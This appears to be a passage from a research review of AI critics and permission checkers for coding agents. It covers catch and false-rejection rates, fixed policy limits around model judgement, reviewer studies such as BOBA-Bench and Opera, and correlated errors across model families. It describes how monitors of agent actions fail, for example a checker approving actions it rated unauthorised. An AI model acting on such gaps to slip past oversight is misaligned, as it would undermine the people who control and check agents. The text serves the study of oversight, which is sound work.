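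The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and, in most cases, software component. They submitted the recorded actions to the same checkers again:

| Checker | Catch rate, original request | False rejection rate, original request | Catch rate, limits stated | False rejection rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% | 92% | 2% |
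| Codex | 7% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% | 80% | 2% |

The checkers did no better than chance with the original requests (Youden's J between −0.11 and 0.09), but J rose to between about 0.7 and 0.9 when the limits were stated.

The checkers initially had to guess about most of the forbidden actions, as a careful person with the same information would have, because 132 of the 143 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions with a stronger model and 77 with the usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model declined to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With Opus 5.5, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

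When the agents repeated all the jobs with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so clear written instructions can work well when nobody is attacking the system. But Codex's checker sometimes identified an action as unauthorised and approved it anyway. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. A fixed rule to refuse any action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16.

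Once someone has stated the limits, ordinary software can often apply them. A rule can compare a file's owner with the user's name as easily as a model can, but both need the right information. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't include the job owner's name, so the checker has to look it up or read the results of an earlier query.

### Fixed limits around a model's judgement

Several recent designs let a model decide only within limits it can't change. In *Trident* (2026), an administrator writes a root policy that covers every task. The root policy for a company's office assistant might allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on file. A model then reads the user's request and writes a narrower policy for that task. A tool call outside the narrower policy needs approval, and nobody can approve a call outside the root policy. If the model misjudges the request, the agent may gain more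 access than the task requires, but never more than the administrator allowed.

For the date parser, the root policy could be the one given earlier, and the task policy could allow changes only to files in the `dates` folder. An executor that found a related fault elsewhere could ask for permission to fix it, but no approval would let it edit the tests.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a method in which ordinary code checks every tool call first, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. The code compares each call with a plan of expected calls, which is drawn up from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything untrusted.

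These systems save time by checking routine calls less strictly, so an attacker will try to make a harmful call look routine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against skipping checks on calls that seem unimportant and against reusing an earlier approval after circumstances change. Permission to publish the project, for instance, should lapse once someone copies a secret key into it.

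## Can critics tell wrong code from right code?

In controlled tests from 2026, language models could nearly always tell whether short, fully specified programs were correct, but they often did little better than chance on changes to real projects. A critic with poor judgement can still help an agent finish more tasks.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested coding agents on long runs of work that nobody checked. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, developed at Amazon, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes that developers had made to the code and its tests together, and kept a change only if the new tests failed before it and passed after it. A model wrote each specification from the tests without seeing the developers' code, and models from three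 families had to agree that the specification was sufficient.

The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, so it keeps only the code from earlier requests. After every submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never receives the results.

One chain extends cleo, a library for building command-line programs. The eighth request is for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function. Two of them must each turn the function into a command when used alone. The ninth request is for decorators that can be combined, and it doesn't mention using one alone. Because the decorators had arrived in the latest commit, GPT-5.6 treated them as having no earlier behaviour to preserve and rewrote them. The new hidden test passed, but two from the eighth request failed for the rest of the chain.

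Three success rates from the study are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests completed when all earlier work has passed its tests | About 95% |
| Requests completed within chains | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| Chains that pass every hidden test at the end | 51% on average, from 39% to 67% |

A request counts as incomplete while a test from an earlier request still fails, so not all of the incomplete requests in the middle row (up to a third) are new failures. Agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests, and another 18.3% were incomplete only because of an earlier failure.

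Most of the fall from 95% to 51% comes from multiplying the success rate over 20 requests. An agent that succeeds at each request 95% of the time, independently, would complete all 20 without a failure in 0.95²⁰ = 36% of chains. The ten models did so in 39%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent repaired the damage before the end.

Unnoticed mistakes also make later requests harder. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on two versions of the code, one with the model's uncorrected mistake and one written by the developers. The models failed 22–29% of the requests on the code with the mistake and 6–14% on the developers' code. Agents did only about one percentage point worse on their own verified code than on the developers' code, which suggests that whether someone has checked the code matters more than who wrote it.

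The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run still failed the request's hidden tests, close to the 8.6% rate for all submissions. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone. Only 30–56% of these test suites accepted the developers' correct code, so an automatic critic that relied on them would reject much of the correct work, as VERIMAP's planner-written checks did on hard programming tasks.

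### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a second agent could find the mistakes. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations.

The reviewer worked in a fresh container and didn't know who had written the code. It could write and run its own tests, with a limit of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time, and could accept, reject or abstain. These are six of the ten results:

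| Reviewer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

The seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model had a J above 0.15.

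Access to tools didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' own tests ran properly in 94–98% of reviews, but the results of those reviews were within two points of the overall rates. For example, a reviewer of the cleo change could run every test it thought of for combined decorators and still miss the broken single ones.

Some of the code labelled wrong may have been acceptable. When a model investigated the disputed failures in the main runs, it blamed the hidden tests for 795 of all 4,787 failures, or 17%, usually because a test demanded more than the specification. If a share m of the "wrong" items is really correct, and reviewers treat them like other correct work, then

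measured J = (1 − m) × true J.

With m at 17%, the true J for Opus 5.5 would be 0.15 / 0.83 = 0.18. Even if a third of the labels were wrong, it would be only 0.23.

### What a weak critic does to the work

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work, of which 250 are wrong. A strict critic catches 60% of the wrong work and rejects 45% of the correct work, which gives it a J of 0.15, as high as any in the experiment. It rejects

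0.60 × 250 = 150 wrong submissions and 0.45 × 750 ≈ 338 correct ones.

It accepts the other 100 wrong submissions and about 412 correct ones, so 19.5% of accepted work is still wrong. Opus 5.5 had the same J but was much more lenient:

| Critic | Wrong work rejected | Correct work rejected | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Strict | 150 | 338 | 19.5% |
| Opus 5.5's rates | 58 | 59 | 21.8% |

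The strict critic lets slightly fewer errors through but rejects almost half of all submissions. At BOBA-Bench's 8.6% rate of new failures, it would reject about 52 wrong submissions and 411 correct ones, or about eight correct submissions for every wrong one. Nobody measured this ratio for the Isotopes critics.

### Where reviewers do better

Reviewers can be very accurate when the request states everything that matters. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The models had no tools and gave only a verdict. After Farrag corrected the labels, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, for a J of about 0.95.

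Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which reports that models often reject correct code and that elaborate prompts can make this worse. When the original study's prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the average false rejection rate was 60.7%. Farrag tested newer models, whose false rejection rate was 20.3% under the original scoring and 5.9% with corrected labels. The original labels were wrong partly because the study's program defined some tests but never ran them, so some faulty programs counted as correct. Farrag still found that asking for explanations and fixes raised false rejections, but by only about two percentage points after the corrections.

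Changes to a large project are harder to judge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude models on 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. Nearly all the wrong patches had passed an ordinary benchmark's tests and then failed a stricter set. The models could read the project and run tests.

Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones at high effort, a setting that makes the model work more before it answers. Its J was 0.49, more than three times its score on BOBA-Bench. At low effort it accepted 67% of the wrong patches, and 18 of its acceptances had no recorded reasoning. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, the high-effort reviewer would reduce the share of wrong patches in accepted work from 16.7% to 8.8%.

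The labels again account for part of the difference. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews, mainly because a test had demanded a detail that the bug report didn't ask for. With the original labels, J was only 0.28. Reviewers can't reliably enforce requirements they haven't been given, and even after the correction, a model judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers to check patches.

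Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, varied the evidence a reviewer receives and kept the reviewer the same. Most of the faults in their main set were omissions, which are hard to see in a patch because it shows only what the agent changed. In one example, a Django function should have rejected anything except true or false. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`. It still accepted the number 1, which equals `True` in Python, even though the check looks right.

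The researchers tried several kinds of evidence:

- With the patch alone, a small Llama model accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set.
- With an organised list of requirements and possible gaps, which nobody had checked, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in that set but rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.
- With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both measures in a larger set, and two judged all 122 cases correctly.

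The last result is an upper limit, because the same official tests were used to label the patches as right or wrong. To work without those tests, Guo and colleagues generated new ones and kept only those that failed on the unpatched code. This system caught 76–80% of the faulty patches but also rejected about two-thirds of the acceptable ones. Its J was 0.10–0.13, similar to that of the best reviewer on BOBA-Bench. These studies suggest that the main obstacle is missing information about what the code must do, although more careful review also helps.

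### What one outside message achieves

Cuadron and Gupta replaced the critic with feedback that was always correct. Whenever a submission failed a hidden test, the agent received a message beginning "External verification of your previous submission failed" and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The message didn't identify the fault.

The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. All ten models improved, by between 1 and 22 points, though for three of them the gain could have been chance. Each repair took place in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out again what the code did. The share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points. Even a source with perfect judgement raised the average by only eight points, which shows that detecting mistakes is only part of the problem, since the agent also has to find and fix them.

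Naming the failing tests helped much more. Here are the shares of mistakes repaired:

| Message | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed", once | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Failed", up to four times | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Names of the failing tests, once | 44.5% | 37.1% |

An agent that has misread a request can respond to a bare rejection by checking its code against the same misreading. The name of a failing test shows it where to look. For the cleo change, a test name containing "argument decorator" would point to the decorator that no longer worked by itself. Agents also made more changes when given the test name, and 12–13% of these repairs broke something else, compared with 5–7% after a bare rejection.

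The researchers also added false alarms. In runs that kept the whole chain in one conversation, they rejected correct submissions at random but still reported every real failure. These are the percentages of 100 chains completed:

| Outside check | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| Always right | 60 | 64 |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58 | 64 |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 47 | 53 |

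About 98% of the unnecessary repairs prompted by false alarms left the code working. But the few that broke it add up over 20 requests, and at the highest false alarm rate, false alarms took up about a third of all model calls. A critic as strict as GPT-6 Astra would therefore lose most of its benefit on a long project, even if it caught every mistake.

### A critic that follows its corrections

Opera, a system from Salesforce, reviews the work while the agent is still doing it. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, describe how it works:

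1. Software between the agent and its model passes a copy of the agent's messages and tool results to the critic. The critic can't run commands or tests itself.
2. The critic reviews the work every five turns, or every ten on long tasks. It also reviews when the agent repeats itself, meets several errors in a row or tries to finish.
3. If the work is going well, the critic stays silent. Otherwise it writes a note about one problem, with the evidence, a correction and a condition for deciding that the problem is solved.
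4. A second call to the critic's model audits the note and blocks it if the evidence is weak or the correction unnecessary.
5. The note stays open until another audit finds evidence that the condition has been met. The critic can change its advice in the meantime, but not the condition.

In one task, an agent had to write code that chooses a language file for the web browser qutebrowser, or chooses none if the folder of language files is missing. The agent's code passed the existing tests, but none of them covered a missing folder. The critic noticed that the code would choose American English in that case, and supplied a short script to test it. The agent added the missing check and ran the script, and the critic closed its note about the problem. The same agent had failed this task in all three runs without a critic.

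Opera's largest gain was 15.0 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software changes. That agent is a small model, and the critic was the much stronger GPT-5.6. The researchers made their detailed comparisons with a larger agent, Qwen3.8-27B, and the same critic. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved over three runs:

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
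|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9 | 78.3 | 39.5 |

Removing the audits eliminated two-thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of it on DeepSWE. The loss on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller than the variation between runs. The critic evidently proposed many corrections that did harm or wasted effort, and the audits stopped some of them by rechecking the evidence. The test removed both audits at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of blocking bad notes from the effect of keeping unresolved ones open.

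Agentic Rubrics, an earlier method, writes up to eight criteria for each task and checks the work against them when the agent tries to finish or stops making progress. In this comparison it achieved about three-quarters of Opera's gain, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require review throughout the task. Opera led by one to two points, again less than the variation between runs.

### Why a poor judge can still help

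GPT-5.6 gave verdicts barely better than chance on BOBA-Bench, yet it improved almost every agent when it served as Opera's critic. These results are compatible because BOBA-Bench's review experiment measures verdicts on finished code, while Opera's tests measure how many tasks an agent solves after it receives advice. Mei and colleagues don't report how often the critic's notes were correct.

An agent can ignore a mistaken objection, or investigate it and keep its code. So a critic helps if it rescues more failing work than it spoils:

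gain = (share wrong × catch rate × repair rate) − (share correct × false rejection rate × damage rate).

Take GPT-5.6's results from BOBA-Bench: a catch rate of 45%, a false rejection rate of 41.5%, repairs after 30% of true alarms and damage after 1.4% of false ones. Suppose, as on DeepSWE, that the agent alone solves 32.4% of tasks. Then

gain = (0.676 × 0.45 × 0.30) − (0.324 × 0.415 × 0.014) = 0.089,

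or 8.9 percentage points. Opera's gain on DeepSWE was also 8.9 points. The exact match is a coincidence, since the figures come from different models and tasks, but it shows that a critic with almost no ability to tell right from wrong could produce a gain of this size.

If a rejection blocked the work, the critic would hold back 41.5% of the correct submissions, and the low damage rate would not make up for that. The result would also be different on a long project, where false alarms accumulate.

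Opera's design may help in ways other than giving the agent extra attempts. Its critic has the agent's commands, errors and test results, while BOBA-Bench's reviewers had only the finished code and what they could discover by running it. The critic's notes also identify a problem and a way to check the repair, which should help for the same reason that naming a failing test did. Early review can prevent wasted work, such as one agent's repeated use of a search command that its system didn't support. Following up catches repairs that an agent attempted but didn't complete. Better information has the most support from the other studies, and early review has the least because checks near the end did nearly as well.

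### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would use the same agent, critic model and tasks throughout, and give each arrangement the same total number of model calls:

| Arrangement | What the critic provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Check again", at random | At the end |
| B | Accept or reject | At the end |
| C | A specific objection | At the end |
| D | A specific objection, after seeing outside test results | At the end |
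| E | A specific objection | During the task |
| F | A specific objection, followed until resolved | During the task |

If B solves no more tasks than A, the critic's judgement adds nothing to a second attempt. Comparing B with C would measure the value of explaining the fault, and comparing C with D would measure the value of better evidence. Comparing C with E would show the effect of timing, and comparing E with F would show the effect of follow-up.

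The researchers should also save the code at every review and later run hidden tests on it. This would give the critic's catch rate and false rejection rate on the same tasks as the final scores. Continuing from each saved copy with and without the critic's objection would show directly how often the objection improved the final code and how often it made it worse.

Such a test would need about 2,400 independent runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 44% of tasks solved. Opera's results on DeepSWE come from 339 runs per system, three for each of 113 tasks.

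## Is a critic more reliable when it is a different model?

Developers often have one company's model review another's work, as the Isotopes system does, hoping that the two make different mistakes. Experiments only partly support this practice. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and switching to a more capable critic can help more than switching to a merely different one.

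### Three kinds of independence

A critic can be independent of the executor in three ways. It can start from a fresh context, without the conversation that led to the executor's solution. It can have different information, such as the bug report or the results of tests that someone else wrote. Or it can be a different model, with different training.

In the date-parser example, the executor never received the rule that the day comes first. A critic using another company's model would probably accept the faulty patch too if it had only the code and the executor's brief. A critic using the same model as the executor would have a good chance of finding the fault if it had the bug report. Using a different model helps only with mistakes that come from the model itself, such as an incorrect assumption about how a library works.

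### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose two critics each miss 30% of the wrong work. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the critics are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same work. With ρ at 0.5, both critics miss

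0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

The second critic is still useful, since the first alone would let through 30% of the errors. But of those 30 percentage points, the second critic now stops 10.5 instead of 21.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

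Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A critic from a different company may therefore miss the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. When the researchers used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

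Adding more critics doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

Even a very large panel with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. Reasonable disagreement is less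 likely to explain shared errors about code that fails a sound test.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, conclude from Kohli's result that extra reviewers help only to the extent that they differ. They recommend combining models from different developers with formal checks, repeated computations and human review.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model configurations to check e-commerce labels. The configurations' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, two critics that each miss 30% of faults would both miss 20% of them if they came from the same family and 16% if they came from different families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any of its members, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

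Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs of models, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

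By the formula, with correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, two critics from one family that each miss 30% would both miss 16.6%. If the second critic came from another family but missed 36%, the figure would be 16.5%, so being slightly weaker cancels the benefit of coming from another family. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, the second critic could miss about 41% before the benefit disappeared.

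Some errors shared by two models can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. For written answers, this check found 30% to 78% of shared errors. It can't find errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

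### Self-review against another family's review

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, compared three reviewers using the same executor. The executor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, and every reviewer judged the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, the executor received the written criticism and could revise its answer once. The reviewers were a separate call to the executor's own model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems.

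| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but its six-point gain could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The gain from review by gpt-oss-20b was much clearer, with 12 more problems solved and none lost (p = 0.0005), but final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two reviewers (p = 0.238). Their values of Youden's J were also close, at 0.51 and 0.54. The main difference was that self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no correct answers that self-review accepted.

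A usage limit cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. He points out that this can only lower the model's measured catch rate. But it can also lower the measured false rejection rate, so the 2% is probably too low.

We can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from using a different model. gpt-oss-20b may be better at olympiad mathematics than the executor. It also added more tokens per problem, 2,844 compared with 1,539 for self-review, and effort alone can change a critic's results considerably. In the Django reviews by Shen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 65% of wrong patches at lower effort and 49% at higher effort. The smaller Haiku 5.5 went from 78% to 51%.

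### What happens after a rejection

A rejection can repair a wrong answer, damage a correct one, leave the answer unchanged or produce a new wrong answer. Tanveer counted each outcome:

| Outcome | Same model | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answer damaged | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answer unchanged | 15 | 1 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another | 23 | 12 |
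| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |

Self-review did little damage mainly because the executor kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. In one of the other three, the executor had correctly answered 17 to a question about circles. The critic misapplied a theorem about triangles to argue that the number must be smaller, and the executor changed its answer to 7. If the executor had changed all 18 correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the result without a critic. A critic with a veto would have blocked the 15 correct answers that the executor kept.

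Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade likewise found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 66.5% to 64.5% after self-review.

Their main finding is that 53–94% of changed answers ended up wrong, across five models, four sets of problems, and both self-review and debate. They call any changed answer a "detection", so the figure doesn't measure how often a critic's verdict was right. In Tanveer's experiment, the equivalent figures were 74% for self-review and 50% for gpt-oss-20b.

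Accuracy falls only if the agents lose more correct answers than they gain, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the score. Nilayam and colleagues argue that more rounds of review can't raise accuracy while most changes end in wrong answers. But on a set of competition problems, debate raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 36.7% to 45.2%, even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong.

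The paper reports that less than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, which can't be true of the science questions. On those questions, 43 of the 126 changed answers became correct, but accuracy still fell. The model must therefore have lost more than 43 correct answers, either by revising them badly or by giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Self-review was therefore a hazard on the science questions, and counting the changes that ended in wrong answers doesn't measure it.

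### Good criticism that the executor ignores

Correct criticism can also have no effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of planner, executor and reviewer with a team of three equal agents that discuss a shared answer and must all approve it. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, and the test used 4,181 competition mathematics problems. A single agent that could retry after a failed submission solved 78.8% of them.

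| | Planner, executor and reviewer | Three equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Valid criticism that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Valid criticism that led to a correct answer | 5% | 29% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |

The dedicated reviewer gave more accurate warnings, but the executor usually submitted the same answer again. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the system still submitted the old one. Separating the reviewer from the executor also protected the executor from bad advice, as the last row shows.

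Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make the executor respond to criticism. When it had to acknowledge the criticism explicitly, it changed its answer even less often (18% of the time), and the system solved only 82.5% of the problems. Putting the criticism directly into the executor's working context raised the score to 86.3%, but valid criticism changed the answer only 23% of the time, still less often than in the original system. So the executor's response to criticism can't be the only explanation for the scores. The equal agents also used 54% more tokens than the planner, executor and reviewer, and their discussion rules made it easier for criticism to change the shared answer.

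These results come from systems that use the same model as critic and executor, so a separate critic role can help even without a different model. However, the system with a reviewer used about eight times as many tokens as the single agent.

### Two reviews by one model or one each by two

A second model may be worth adding if it finds errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). Each piece contained five planted errors, and reviewers examined the work in 900 sessions.

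The most useful comparison is between two pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), and the adjusted p-value for the difference was 0.006. Neither reviewer received the original request, so the information available and the freshness of the context were roughly the same for both pairs.

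Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed 65 of the same errors, whereas two independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have shared about 54 misses. That implies a correlation of 0.31 between the models' misses, close to other studies' estimates for models from different families.

GPT-5.4's greater ability may explain much of the mixed pair's gain. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its single review, while Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29, so any pair of Claude reviews included one that found far fewer errors than GPT-5.4 did. The mixed pair had no significant advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where all the sessions succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 (p = 0.184).

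Song's results for single reviews also suggest that a different model is not always a better critic. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%).

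A fresh context made little difference. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original session, 1.5 points lower than in a new one. Withholding the request from the outside models changed their scores by −0.2 to +3.0 points. Many of the planted errors, such as contradictions, were visible in the work itself, so the request may have added little. In the code reviews, by contrast, official test results made nearly every reviewer more accurate.

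The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Song acknowledges:

- It has a single author, who relied on his own earlier experiments for the work, the planted errors and the Claude reviews.
- The Claude reviews survive only as files written by another session, with no original model output to check them against. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.
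- In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews were in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. It may have missed errors that Claude found.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to.

The language problem could have inflated the mixed pair's advantage, so Song's result is a reason to try a second model but weak evidence of how much one helps.

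### A different model or a better one?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for using a different model as the critic. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate the answers accepted by the critic were than the full set of answers. The gain was largest when the critic came from another model family and smallest when a model checked itself. It also shrank as the critic's own answers became more similar to the executor's. Strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

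One reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds less. Signs of self-checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The averages also combine the effect of the critic's independence with the effect of differences in ability. When a strong model reviews other families, many of the executors are weaker than it is and leave more errors to remove. For example, if a critic rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the executor is right half the time, 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 19 points. With an executor that is right 90% of the time, the same critic adds only five points.

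A fairer comparison has two models review both their own work and each other's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it returned a final program instead of a verdict. The figures are percentages of programs that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
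|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Write G(A, B) for the gain when model B reviews model A's work. The benefit of being different is

½ [G(A, B) + G(B, A) − G(A, A) − G(B, B)].

Each model appears once as a writer and once as a reviewer on both sides of the subtraction, so simple differences in ability cancel out. Here the result is

½ (−8.6 + 18.1 − 0 − 12.9) = −1.7 points.

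Using a different model as the critic brought no benefit on average, and the small loss could be due to chance. The critic's ability mattered more. Averaged over both writers, Claude's reviews added 9.1 points and GPT-5.5's added 2.2. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's programs and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a faulty one.

The cancellation is imperfect because only ten of Claude's drafts failed and could be repaired, while 106 worked and could be broken. Xiang and colleagues also required the reviewer to write out a program even when it had no objection, which may have encouraged needless changes. An executor that could reject bad advice might have kept some of the 13 working programs that the reviewer broke.

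A better test would use the same layout with more models and a separate executor. BOBA-Bench already paired ten models in this way, but all of them judged its code poorly. The new test should use tasks on which reviewers can do well, and keep these conditions fixed:

- Every reviewer starts in a fresh context, with the same request, code and test results.
- Every reviewer gets the same limits on tokens and tool calls, since equal effort settings can mean different amounts of work.
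- The reviewer gives a verdict and a specific objection, and the writer revises its own work without being told which model objected.
- Each model also reviews the same work twice, so that a pair of different models can be compared with a pair of reviews by one model.

The researchers could then apply the formula separately to the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the final score. They should also compare pairs of models with similar catch rates to see whether different models miss different errors when neither is the better reviewer.

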